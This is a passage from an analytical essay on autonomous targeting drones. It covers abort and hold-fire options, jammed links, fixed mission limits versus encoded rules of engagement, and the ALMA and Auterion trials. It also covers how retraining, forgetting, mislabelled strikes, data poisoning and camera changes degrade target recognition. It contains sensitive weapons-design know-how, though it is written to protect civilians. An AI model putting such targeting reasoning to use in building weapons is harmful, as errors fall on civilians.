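Such an alert can only be a reason not to attack, because detecting no one does not mean the area is empty. It also has to come early enough for the drone to turn, and a drone 100 metres away may have only about three seconds to do so.

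A weapon that turns away also needs somewhere safe to go. Devitt asks whether a projectile should abort on its own when a child walks into the building it is about to hit, and suggests preventing the harm seems just. That is persuasive if the projectile can divert to an empty field. In a city, a drone that swerves may hit another building, as happened in Zaporizhzhia when a drone failed to get round one. Planners would need to choose an approach path that leaves room to abort.

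An enemy can exploit this caution, for example by parking a launcher beside a school or painting a red cross on a depot. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a protected symbol does not prove that a site is protected, because somebody may be misusing it. The old American manual objected to presuming civilian status for much the same reason. This is a real military disadvantage, but human soldiers who follow the law already face it, and the people at the school are still civilians. A person with more information can sometimes work out that the symbol is false, but a drone alone usually can't, so it should hold fire.

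### What to do after holding fire

A drone that holds fire is still carrying explosives. It can circle and wait, return, destroy itself or ask a person.

Circling gives the drone time for another look, but a small battery soon runs down, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover. Returning saves the drone, though somebody has to land and disarm it, and an enemy may follow it to its operators. A drone can destroy itself safely only where the blast and fragments will hurt nobody, and its operators would have to choose that place before launch. Disarming the warhead and landing avoids the blast, but leaves explosives on the ground and may let the enemy recover the software.

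Operators might also want the drone to move on to its next-best target. This is reasonable if that target would have met the threshold for attack on its own. But if the threshold falls as the battery runs down, the drone will eventually attack something it should have rejected because it found nothing better.

Asking a person is often the best choice. When an autonomous weapon can't stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, the Department of Defense allows it to ask a person instead of breaking off the attack.

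This requirement does not mention doubt about a target's identity. If a drone attacks the wrong truck with a high confidence score, on time and inside its area, it has not clearly violated the requirement. A commander could partly address this by including a minimum confidence score among the limits. A separate provision requires the design to account for risks to non-targets.

### Asking through a jammed link

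Jamming makes self-targeting drones attractive, but it also cuts the link a drone needs to refer a question to its operator. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must allow for. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not "never engaging targets". An American drone may therefore attack without a link if it stays within its limits, but it must end the engagement if it needs an answer from its operator and can't get one.

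The earlier example of 100 detections shows how much a missing reply matters. Suppose the drone attacks the 60 high-scoring detections and asks a person about the other 40. The person approves 90% of the real targets and 20% of the wrong ones. The table compares this with the alternatives, including a jammed link that works for only one question in five.

| What the drone does with the 40 low-scoring detections | Wrong attacks | Real targets attacked |
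|---|---|---|
| Attacks them all | 11 | 89 |
| Holds fire on them all | 1 | 59 |
| Asks, and the link always works | 3 | 86 |
| Asks through a jammed link, and holds fire if there is no answer | 1.4 | 64.4 |
| Asks through a jammed link, and attacks if there is no answer | 9.4 | 88.4 |

When the link works, a drone that asks a human before firing hits most of the real targets it would miss by holding fire, but it also makes two more wrong attacks. When the link is jammed, the result depends almost entirely on what the drone does if nobody answers. If it treats silence as approval, the human check prevents fewer than 2 of the 11 wrong attacks.

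If a drone holds fire when it is unsure, the enemy could save most of the low-scoring targets by jamming its radio link. Armies can weaken that defence without letting the drone fire on unconfirmed targets. They can connect the drone to its operator by cable, which radio jamming does not affect, or program it to fly back to where its link works and send the operator a picture. The target may have moved by then, and the drone would have to find it again before it could act on the operator's answer.

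## Are fixed mission limits safer than flexible rules of conduct?

Commanders can restrict a self-targeting drone with fixed mission limits, which they set before launch, such as an area, a time window and a list of permitted target classes. They can also give it flexible rules of conduct, which a person or the drone has to interpret on the spot, such as a rule that allows force against anyone who shows hostile intent. For current drones, fixed limits are safer because a drone can check the time and its position far more reliably than it can judge what a person is about to do. But fixed limits protect civilians only if the commander chooses them well, and most cannot account for changes after launch.

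### What each limit prevents

| Limit | What it prevents | What the drone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside a boundary | Its own position and the target's |
| Time window | Attacks based on old information | The time |
| Permitted classes | Attacks on objects that the software recognises as something else | The object's class |
| Equipment only | Attacks aimed at people | Whether the object is a person |
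| Number of attacks | Repeats of the same error | How often it has attacked |
| No-strike list | Attacks on listed sites, such as hospitals | Both positions, and an accurate list |

A clock and a counter rarely fail, but position is harder to determine when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The two limits that depend on recognising an object are only as reliable as the recognition software.

An area limit reduces the number of civilian vehicles a drone encounters, but it doesn't necessarily make each attack more likely to be aimed at a real target. In the earlier example of a road with 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them targets, about 15% of the software's reports were correct. If the commander halves the area and the two halves are alike, the drone passes 500 vehicles and 5 targets. Correct and wrong reports both fall by half, so precision is still 15%. If the commander instead draws the boundary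 around a military assembly area with 100 vehicles, 8 of them targets, the same software makes about 7 correct reports and 5 wrong ones, and precision rises to 61%.

A no-strike list needs a margin around each site. If the drone's estimate of a target's position can be off by 20 metres and fragments from its warhead can injure people 50 metres away, the margin around a clinic has to be at least 70 metres.

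Limiting a drone to attacking equipment does not protect the people inside or next to that equipment. Limiting the number of attacks matters for drones that drop explosives and fly on, but makes no difference for a drone that explodes on impact. Such a limit is also hard to apply to a group. If 200 single-use drones share a flawed target profile, they can make the same mistake 200 times, and capping their total attacks would require them to share a count by radio.

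In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war, mentions another benefit of limiting a weapon to one attack. A weapon that strikes only once cannot go on to kill the people it wounded, so it has less need to recognise who is out of the fight.

### Harpy and the ALMA trial

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It has been in service since the 1990s and can attack radar transmitters whose locations nobody knew at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. It identifies its permitted class of targets by radio signal instead of by image, so a truck full of pipes can't trigger it. Some radars are civilian, though, and Wood accepts that radar-homing missiles may hit them. This class limit is therefore much safer over a stretch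 of front with no civilian radar than near an airport. The signal also gives no information about who lives next to the transmitter.

In January 2026, a small Swedish drone chose its target from camera images while flying over a snow-covered test range. It was part of BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme and used software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. A person started the mission by pressing a button, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

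The headlines suggest more certainty about how much the drone decided than the articles support. TechRadar's headline refers to a human-drawn map, but its article mentions only parameters that people set. Tom's Hardware describes them as parameters for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle. If the operators had named that kind of vehicle in advance, the ranking had little effect on the choice of target. Neither article gives the size of the area, the length of the time window or the permitted target classes.

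Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the developer's account, explains how such a ranking works. It describes a winter test in Karlskoga, where the ALMA trial also took place, but it lists a launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as targets, and Tom's Hardware treats the test as a separate demonstration. The software detects objects, estimates their positions and scores each one with a weighted formula. The objects it compares can differ in class, confidence score and number of sightings. It updates the ranking continuously, so if an object with a higher score appears during the flight, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last known position and searches again.

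The operators of such a drone approve a way of ranking targets, and the target it selects may be a vehicle nobody had seen at launch. None of the five modules Scaleout describes checks for people near the target. That is harmless on a closed range, but in a war the mission limits would be the only protection for bystanders.

The way the drone measures distance also creates a weakness in those limits. It has no depth sensor, so it works out the distance from the known size of the object:

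$$d = \frac{F\,W}{w}$$

Here $W$ is the object's real width, $w$ is its width in pixels, and $F$ is a constant of the camera. The software gets $W$ from the class it has assigned. If it mistakes a 6-metre civilian truck 400 metres away for a 12-metre launcher, it calculates a distance of 800 metres. If the truck is in a town that ends 600 metres ahead of the drone, the software places it outside the town, in the permitted area. The truck then passes both the class check and the area check because of a single recognition error.

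Scaleout reports that averaging many detections brought its position estimates to within one or two metres of the truth. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't correct a misclassification, which gives every estimate the same wrong size. A better protection is to keep checking the estimated position against the boundary during the approach. In this example, the estimated position moves back inside the town once the drone is within 200 metres of the truck. At 20 metres a second, that leaves the drone 10 seconds to turn away.

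### How limits fail

Commanders draw mission boundaries on maps that may be out of date. Samuel Bendett of CNA told Defense News (*European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting*, 2025) that a drone relying on stored data would have nothing else to base a strike on, which is a problem when the battlefield changes quickly. The school in Minab shows how old the data can be. If the drone is jammed, it cannot receive a correction.

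Civilians can also enter an area that was empty when somebody checked it. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters every four hours on average and the arrivals are independent. The chance that at least one has entered after $t$ hours is

$$1-e^{-t/4}$$

which is 12% after half an hour and 53% after three hours. A time window therefore limits how wrong the map can become. The formula is too optimistic if people flee a nearby village together, because then the area can go from empty to crowded in minutes. A very short window has its own cost, since the drone may run out of time before it finds anything.

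Some permitted target classes, such as excavators, trucks and radars, include civilian objects. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and launch assaults. A drone limited to tanks won't attack those assault vehicles, but permitting pickups as well would put farmers who drive them at risk. Class limits work best for things that civilians don't have, such as warships or missiles in flight.

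Fixed limits also fail when soldiers surrender. Suppose a tank's crew climbs out and raises its hands as a drone approaches. The tank is still a permitted class of target, inside the permitted area and time window, so every limit allows the attack. Wood cites claims that South Korean sentry guns can recognise surrender. But those guns guard fixed positions and can give spoken warnings, so their task is easier than an attack drone's.

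The limits can also be wrong from the start, as the target profile in Zaporizhzhia reportedly was.

### Turning flexible rules into software

The best-known attempt to encode rules of conduct is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described in 2009. When other software on the drone proposes an attack, the governor checks it against constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no order calls for the attack. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon and aiming point that would cause the least harm to civilians.

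To apply its rules, the governor needs data on whether the target is hostile, which protected sites are nearby, how many civilians are in range and how valuable the target is. Arkin's group tested the governor in simulations, where the programmers can supply these facts. A real drone has to obtain them from its sensors and stored data. If it wrongly marks a farmer as hostile, the governor will apply the rules for hostile targets to him.

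Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects in *Humanitarian Algorithms* that the governor only restrains attacks that other software has already generated. He calls the governor a bottleneck and worries that a short list of constraints could block many lawful attacks. That would matter to an army, but the greater danger for civilians is that the list lacks a prohibition that should have applied.

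Musandu proposes a larger set of rules. The drone compiles a "codified key" for each object, which records whether it is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, and whether it is a combatant. The key also includes the time, the object's assumed value, the drone's remaining fuel and what else is nearby. The key then activates one of 14 rules. These include attacking a pre-programmed target, inviting a human operator to attack, returning fire at an aggressor, tracking but not attacking someone who has surrendered, and stopping when a ceasefire timetable begins. Another rule aborts an attack when a missile in flight detects that the "man planting a road-side bomb" is a toddler playing marbles.

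The 14 rules form 91 possible pairs, and some pairs will conflict. For example, a man who shoots at the drone and then drops his rifle could activate both the rule for aggressors and the rule for surrender. If a key activates more than one rule, Musandu sensibly has the drone cancel the resulting actions and wait for a new key.

The harder problem is that the keys already include the judgment the drone has to make. Applying a rule to somebody already identified as a hostile combatant is easy, but no sensor measures hostility. Musandu recognized that object recognition was weak at the time, citing a system that was 15.8% accurate across 20,000 categories, which he says was not good enough for war. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but identifying the toddler's toys more accurately would not establish intent.

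Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed "minimally just autonomy", which requires much less of the sensors. The software only has to recognise things it must not attack, such as a red cross or a person surrendering, and hold fire when it detects them. It doesn't have to identify the enemy. But most civilians carry no protected sign. If another part of the system had chosen the truck of a man driving vegetables to market, this design would not save him, because he would have no red cross on his roof and no reason to surrender.

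In *Cutting the Cord*, Trsek (2014), a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, takes another approach and uses only things that sensors can measure. A machine cannot feel threatened, he observes, so hostile intent has to be defined by a set of quantities. He argues that this is largely how air combat works already. Pilots fire at aircraft they can't see, based on origin, altitude, speed, heading, radar emissions and the absence of a friendly identification signal. Software could check the same list. Commanders would set a required confidence level for each type of target, and the drone would not fire unless it reached that level.

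This is the most practical of the proposals, partly because Trsek limits it to aircraft and pre-planned targets on the ground. He concedes that machines may not be able to tell a terrorist in ordinary clothes from a civilian. Even in the air, the inputs can fail. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Soviet-made Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. An image database might have done better at telling the two apart. But the helicopters' identification equipment was also set incorrectly and its replies were intermittent, so software that relied on those replies would have had the same bad information.

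Engineers can also write rules in formal logic, for example

$$\text{Attack}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Hostile}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{Surrendering}(x)$$

and try to prove that the program never breaks them. Such a proof would be valuable, because it would rule out a whole class of programming errors. It would show that the drone attacks only objects marked "hostile" and never those marked "surrendering". Whether the marks are correct is a question about cameras and training data, and the proof doesn't touch it.

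Large language models might avoid the need to translate rules into symbols, since they can process orders written in English. Scout AI, an American company, is combining large models with weapons. Its chief technology officer, Collin Otis, says its software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement, according to TechSpot, but the company expects to need at least another year of development before its system is ready. A language model would still depend on a description of the scene. If the vision software describes a man with a shovel as "man with rifle", the model may reach the wrong answer even if its reasoning is flawless. It could also interpret the same order differently when somebody rephrases it, which would make the model harder to test.

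Armies already give people flexible orders through mission command, in which a leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates decide how to achieve the goal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that this suits increasingly autonomous machines better than close human control, which they consider a form of micromanagement. But they also list trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles. A sergeant who knows that the aim is to keep a road open for refugees will not attack the refugees' trucks, even if nobody mentioned trucks, whereas a drone with a weighted formula has only the weights to go on. The constraints are the part of mission command that transfers easily to a drone, and they are fixed limits.

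### A pickup with long tubes

Suppose a drone is circling over a checkpoint. A pickup carrying long tubes approaches and stops 80 metres away, and a person gets out. The tubes could be rockets or plumbing pipes.

Under fixed limits, the drone may attack tanks and rocket launchers on one kilometre of road until 8 a.m. The time and the vehicle's position are within those limits, so whether the drone attacks depends on how its software labels the vehicle. It attacks if the label is "multiple rocket launcher". If the label is "truck", it holds fire, and the guards may die if the tubes are rockets. The limits don't cover speed or behaviour, so the driver's stopping, as the guards would want, doesn't affect the decision.

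Under a flexible rule, the drone may attack anyone who shows hostile intent, and its software estimates intent from sensor data. Suppose the odds that an approaching driver is an attacker start at 1 to 1,000. If half of attackers carry long tubes but only 1% of other drivers do, detecting the tubes raises the odds to 1 to 20. If 30% of attackers stop and get out at this distance, compared with 90% of other drivers, the odds fall to 1 to 60 when the driver does so. So far, the flexible system has done well, because it has used evidence that the fixed limits exclude and has held fire.

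Then the man lifts a tube onto his shoulder. If 60% of attackers would do this at that point, and 10% of other people would too, for example to carry a pipe, the odds that he is an attacker rise to 1 to 10. That is a probability of 9%, below the drone's threshold of 90%, so it still holds fire. But if the developers had assumed that only 0.1% of other people would do it, the odds would be 10 to 1, or 91%, and the drone would kill him. Nobody has measured how often plumbers carry pipes on their shoulders at checkpoints, so the decision depends on a guess the developers made months earlier.

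The other designs would handle the pickup as follows.

| Design | What it does | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | Blocks the attack unless other software has marked the pickup as hostile | Either error, if that mark is wrong |
| Minimally just design | Cancels an attack if it recognises a protected sign or a surrender | Killing a plumber who shows neither |
| Musandu's 14 rules | Can invite an operator to attack if no rule forbids it | The operator treats the invitation as advice |
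| Trsek's thresholds | Holds fire unless the match with a known target is good enough | Missing a home-made launcher that is not in the database |

The commander could also avoid the problem with a fixed limit that forbids the drone to attack anything within 300 metres of the checkpoint. The guards would then have to deal with the pickup. This puts them at more risk, and CNA's 2018 report raises the question of whether autonomous weapons should be treated differently when they are defending people. But the guards can shout to the driver and look at the tubes, so they can find out what he wants much more easily than the drone can.

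### Predictability and responsiveness

Fixed limits are easier to test. Six limits that an object can either pass or fail produce 64 combinations, and engineers can check that the program behaves correctly in every one. A flexible system that weighs 20 cues, each with three possible values, has about 3.5 billion combinations, and developers can test only a small sample. Fixed limits also let a commander state the worst case before launch, such as one attack inside a set boundary before 8 a.m., while nobody can give a similar guarantee for software that interprets behaviour.

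Fixed limits guarantee less than they seem to, because the recognition software inside a fixed-limit drone is as hard to test as any other. A weapon can also be predictable and still be unsafe, as a landmine is when it kills whoever steps on it. The case for flexible rules rests on events that no commander can foresee, such as a tank crew raising its hands. A drone that could reliably respond to such events would be safer than one that couldn't, but reliability is hard to ensure because a drone that is able to respond can also respond wrongly.

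Wood argues that much of this debate wrongly expects weapons to comply with the principle of distinction, which binds attackers. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell civilians from combatants. The legal question is whether a person used a particular weapon properly in a particular place.

Wood illustrates this with an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work in the building, and he supposes the law would tolerate up to 20 civilian deaths because the target is so important. The attacker can drop a bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five cleaners and secretaries. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, he concludes that the duty of precaution normally requires the attacker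 to choose it.

One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone aims at them. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot commit a breach. The attacker directed both weapons at the same headquarters, with the same intention and the same knowledge that civilians would die. If the drone's poor discrimination made its use unlawful, using the bomb would be worse, because it doesn't discriminate at all.

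The reply works for the headquarters because the whole building is a lawful target. It doesn't work for a drone that searches a district for military trucks, because the district is not a military objective and Additional Protocol I forbids bombarding separate targets in a town as if they were one. Wood's argument is strongest when the area limit is tight, and he warns that autonomous weapons without limits on time and area could endanger large areas. His argument also assumes that the attacker can predict the three to five deaths, and outsiders can't check that without published error rates.

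His proposal for wars in which fighters wear no uniform is less convincing. He suggests treating everyone as a civilian until they take part in the fighting, for example by pointing a weapon at friendly troops, and says object recognition can largely establish this. The rule is sensible for soldiers, but a drone that misclassifies a broom as a rifle could also classify a man sweeping towards a patrol as aiming a weapon at the troops.

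Lewis, who wrote CNA's 2018 report, warns against judging any of these systems by whether they follow rules. He cites a study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate bad human driving. The figure comes from early vehicles and may not hold for later ones, but a drone could similarly obey every limit on every mission and kill more civilians than the artillery it replaced. Lewis argues that complying with the law of war is necessary, but that the aim is to avoid killing the wrong people.

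This criticism applies to encoded rules of conduct as much as to fixed limits. If anything, CNA's evidence favours setting limits early, since civilian casualties in Afghanistan fell after forces moved some targeting work ahead of the operation. Drawing a boundary is this kind of work if planners first study who lives inside it, rather than copying it from an old map to satisfy a regulation.

### Software that can only cancel an attack

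Developers could combine the two approaches by allowing flexible software to narrow what a person has authorised but never to widen it. A commander sets the fixed limits or picks the target. The drone may then attack only if

$$\text{the attack is within the limits} \;\wedge\; \text{no check objects}$$

The checks could look for surrender, a red cross, a child or a school bus. They could be far from perfect, since a bad check might cancel a lawful attack but could not authorise an unlawful one. The minimally just design works this way. Musandu accepts the same principle for patterns that a weapon learns by itself, which he would use only to inspect or restrain attacks. But he breaks it in one of his own rules, which starts an attack when the drone has learned from a person's behaviour that they are hostile.

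The same principle could apply to radio messages. A drone could accept an order to stop even over a poor link, because a false order would only end the mission. It would ignore orders to enlarge its area or add a target class, since an enemy could forge one to direct the drone at anybody. If the link might fail completely, the authorisation could expire unless the operator renewed it.

A test in Florida in January 2026 shows how a person might set the outer bound. One operator controlled three strike drones, which the company Auterion had made to work together, and they hit three separate targets at the same time. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Under the asymmetric design, each drone could still have abandoned its target but could not have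 switched to a better one. Scaleout's software, which can switch to any vehicle with a higher score, would comply with that design only if the commander had authorised the whole class of vehicles.

The design gives up some military value, because a drone could not return fire at an unlisted attacker and an enemy could deliberately set off its checks. It could also make commanders less careful. Suppose fixed limits alone lead to 90 correct attacks and 10 wrong ones, and the checks cancel 4 of the wrong attacks and 5% of the correct ones. That leaves about 86 correct attacks and 6 wrong ones, which is better overall. But if the commander trusts the checks and doubles the mission area, the limits may allow 20 wrong attacks. The checks would cancel 8 of these, leaving 12, which is more than the 10 expected with the smaller area and no checks. To get the benefit, commanders have to set the limits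 as if the checks did not exist.

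## How can retraining or a new sensor make a tested weapon worse?

Mission limits and last-second checks both depend on recognition software tested at a particular time, and a war soon makes it out of date. The enemy fields new vehicles, changes its camouflage and puts out decoys, and the seasons change the background. If nobody retrains the model, it becomes less accurate, which Colijn and Podar call degradation.

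In retraining, people update the recognition model with new data between missions. The U.S. Department of Defense expects this, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires testers to confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Never retraining would be dangerous, but each update replaces a version that passed its tests with one that may behave differently.

### How an update reaches a drone

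Suppose Russian crews cover their trucks with a new kind of netting, and Ukrainian software stops recognising them. Drone video of the trucks goes into DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Annotators draw boxes around the trucks and label them. The labelled frames can then be added to Avengers Labs, a training platform. It held 5 million frames when the government opened it to Ukrainian companies in August 2026, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

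Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explains in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that companies submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, which trains the model on the footage. The companies can't copy or extract the data. Once the new version passes its tests, somebody has to install it on the drones.

Many weapons now draw on the same data. Brave1 Dataroom, a second Ukrainian platform, was built with the American company Palantir and began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones (Digital State, *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*). By June 2026, more than 100 companies were using it (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). In August, Britain signed an agreement for access to Avengers Labs,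 and a defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". With shared data, companies don't each have to collect their own images, but a labelling error can affect all of their products.

Much less information is public about testing and release. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, a system trained on the Avengers data analyses over 100,000 video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets. The 70% figure measures recall, so it doesn't count false alarms, and the rate could differ greatly between tanks and infantry. The article lists tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets among the data's contents, but no ambulances or buses. The data may include them, but if it doesn't, developers who can't browse the footage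 may not notice. The article also gives no retraining schedule, test results for each class or procedure for withdrawing a bad version.

### Better on average, worse on ambulances

Suppose engineers test each version on the same 1,000 images, 50 of which show ambulances.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, out of 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| Ambulances misread, out of 50 | 1 | 6 |
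| Other objects misread, out of 950 | 99 | 64 |

Suppose a new version of a target classifier raises overall accuracy from 90% to 93% but also raises the error rate for ambulances from 2% to 12%. If the engineers look only at overall accuracy, they will release the new version.

Whether they should depends on the cost of each error. If misreading an ambulance is $k$ times as bad as misreading anything else, the old version's errors cost $99+k$ and the new version's cost $64+6k$. The new version is worse when

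$$64 + 6k > 99 + k$$

which means when $k$ is greater than 7. For a weapon it could easily be greater, though this depends on the wrong label. An ambulance misread as a delivery van is safe if the drone may not attack vans. One misread as a military truck may not be. Engineers therefore need to count how many ambulances the software puts into a permitted target class, as well as how many it gets wrong.

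*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an image that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that are negative flips. In the example it is at least 0.5%, because at least five ambulances flipped, but it could be much higher. If the update corrected 70 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, the total number of errors would still fall by 30, but the rate would be 4%.

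Negative flips can occur even when the training data is good. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) found in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* that simply retraining language software on an updated collection introduces them. Even with unchanged data, a new network design can make fewer errors overall but get some examples wrong that the old one got right, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). Resistance to manipulated inputs can change in the same way, so an enemy's trick that failed against the old version may work against the new one.

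### Forgetting

Retraining a network only on new pictures can make it lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same numbers to recognise every class. If the new pictures show only trucks under netting, the loss formula doesn't penalise the network for getting worse at recognising ambulances.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained one detector to find drones in the air, using three collections of thermal images in turn. After each round, they retested it on images from the first collection. The table gives its average precision (AP), where 1 is a perfect score.

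| Size of the drone in the image | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Small | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| Normal | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| Large | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
| All sizes | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.068 |

In round 2, the researchers penalised the detector for departing from the earlier version's outputs, and it kept 95% of its original score. In round 3, they did not use this penalty. The drones in the third collection were almost all tiny or small, and none were large. Within one pass through the new images, the detector's score on large drones fell to almost nothing. The retraining also brought little benefit, since the detector's best score on the third collection was only 0.083.

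The experiment doesn't establish how much of the drop came from the change in size. The researchers ran round 3 only once, and with different training settings from round 2. Drones against the sky are also easier to detect than vehicles in a town. Still, a drop from 0.640 to 0.068 is too large to dismiss as noise, and it was largest for large drones, as expected if the missing pictures were the cause.

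The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some old images into the new training set. Nguyen and colleagues stored 300 old images, 75 of each size, and repeated round 3. The overall score then fell only to 0.451 (about two-thirds of the original) with randomly chosen images, or to 0.362 with images chosen as typical of their size. The score for large drones, however, fell to 0.129, or 28% of its original value, a much worse result that again can't be seen in the average.

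Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning on the Fly*, tested replay on a detector small enough for a drone. They added five classes one at a time: three similar types of ground vehicle, then drones, then people. With plain retraining, the detector forgot the earlier classes. When they replayed 5% of the old images, chosen at random, the final strict AP averaged 61% across the classes. Choosing the images on which detection had deteriorated most raised this to 83%. With 25% of the old images, random choice reached 85% and the targeted choice 88%. The data came from a controlled indoor setting, so the scores would probably be lower over a battlefield.

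Random replay is a poor way to preserve a model's recognition of rare objects. If 5 per cent of 5 million frames are replayed and ambulances appear in 1 frame in 10,000, only about 25 of the 250,000 replayed frames will show one. A fixed quota for each protected class would avoid this. An army with enough computing time can also retrain on all its data, which removes most of the forgetting but still leaves negative flips.

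### Wrong labels

Annotators who have to keep up with a war will make mistakes, and software increasingly does part of their work. Nae and colleagues used a large model to label 14,400 frames and then had people check them all. About 200, or 1.4%, needed correction, and the scenes were simpler than most combat footage. At that rate, about 70,000 of 5 million frames would need correction. Nae and colleagues warn that any remaining errors may accumulate from one update to the next.

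Text and marks on the screen can also mislead the software. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) reviewed public thermal datasets in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* and found timestamps, headings and aiming marks printed over the images. One of their detectors reported stray characters as drones. Combat video could cause a similar problem if pilots keep an aiming mark on the vehicle they are about to hit. A network trained on that video may learn that the mark is part of the target, but a self-targeting drone's camera has no such mark.

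An army makes a more serious error if it logs every struck object as a confirmed target. Suppose the training collection has 1,000 frames of trucks loaded with pipes, all correctly labelled "truck". Drones then mistake 20 such trucks for rocket launchers and attack them. The army logs them as launchers and adds 50 frames of each to the collection. Half of the 2,000 frames of pipe trucks are now labelled "launcher", so a well-trained network would give such a truck a score of about 50% for "launcher". Later drones are more likely to attack pipe trucks, and each attack adds more wrong labels.

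Testing on the same log would hide the problem. If 80 of 100 struck objects were launchers and 20 were pipe trucks, the true precision is 80%, but the log lists all 100 as launchers, so the measured precision would be 100%. The army can prevent this by confirming strikes with evidence that did not come from the targeting software, such as a later picture of the wreck, and by keeping unconfirmed strikes out of both training and testing.

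Nothing published shows that Ukraine or Russia labels strikes this way. But UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian footage includes attacks on soldiers and vehicles, and people trying to evade drones. If nearly everyone who runs from a drone in the training data is a soldier, the software may label a running farmer as a soldier.

An attacker can also corrupt the training data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. With access to the data, the attacker may add wrong labels, or alter pictures so that the trained software fails only when a particular feature is present. Ordinary tests can miss this failure because the test images don't contain that feature. An enemy without access can still put out decoys and hope that annotators label them as real.

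The directive also lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure. Euromaidan Press reports that companies must show they have no ties to Russia before they can use Avengers Labs. This requirement mainly protects the data from theft. Protecting it from tampering also requires a record of who supplied and labelled each frame, so that engineers can remove everything from a source they no longer trust and retrain the model.

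### A new camera or lens

A new camera changes every image the software receives, even if the software stays the same. Resolution, contrast and noise may all differ. A manufacturer may switch cameras simply because its supplier has run out of the old model.

Lenhard and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center and two universities, compared two thermal cameras that had filmed the same drone flights. They trained a separate detector on each camera's images, then tested both detectors on both sets of images and scored them with a lenient form of average precision (AP).

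| Trained on | Tested on FLIR images | Tested on InfraTec images |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR, 640 × 480 pixels | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec, 1024 × 768 pixels | 0.614 | 0.690 |

The detector trained on InfraTec images did almost as well on FLIR images as the detector trained on FLIR images. But the FLIR-trained detector scored about a third lower on InfraTec images than the InfraTec-trained one. The cameras had different viewpoints and fields of view, so not all of the loss came from the sensors. Even so, an engineer who ran only the first test could have concluded that the two cameras were interchangeable.

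Other experiments found smaller effects. In *UniISP* (2026), image-processing software trained on a Sony camera came within 2.1 percentage points of the baseline on a Nikon. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports that small to moderate losses of image quality caused no sudden breakdown in detecting ships, although performance generally fell when each pixel covered 200 centimetres instead of 100. That experiment did not statistically analyse how much the results varied. Testing each camera with the software is sensible because a camera's specifications don't reliably predict the result.

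Changing the lens has a more predictable effect on a target's size in the image. The truck that was about 27 pixels wide at 500 metres in the earlier 60-degree view is 15 pixels wide with a 90-degree lens. A narrower view can also cause problems. *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection* (2026) found that narrowing the view to 45 degrees reduced a detector's performance by about 14%, or by about 9% if the detector had been trained on varied settings. The tests used event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames.

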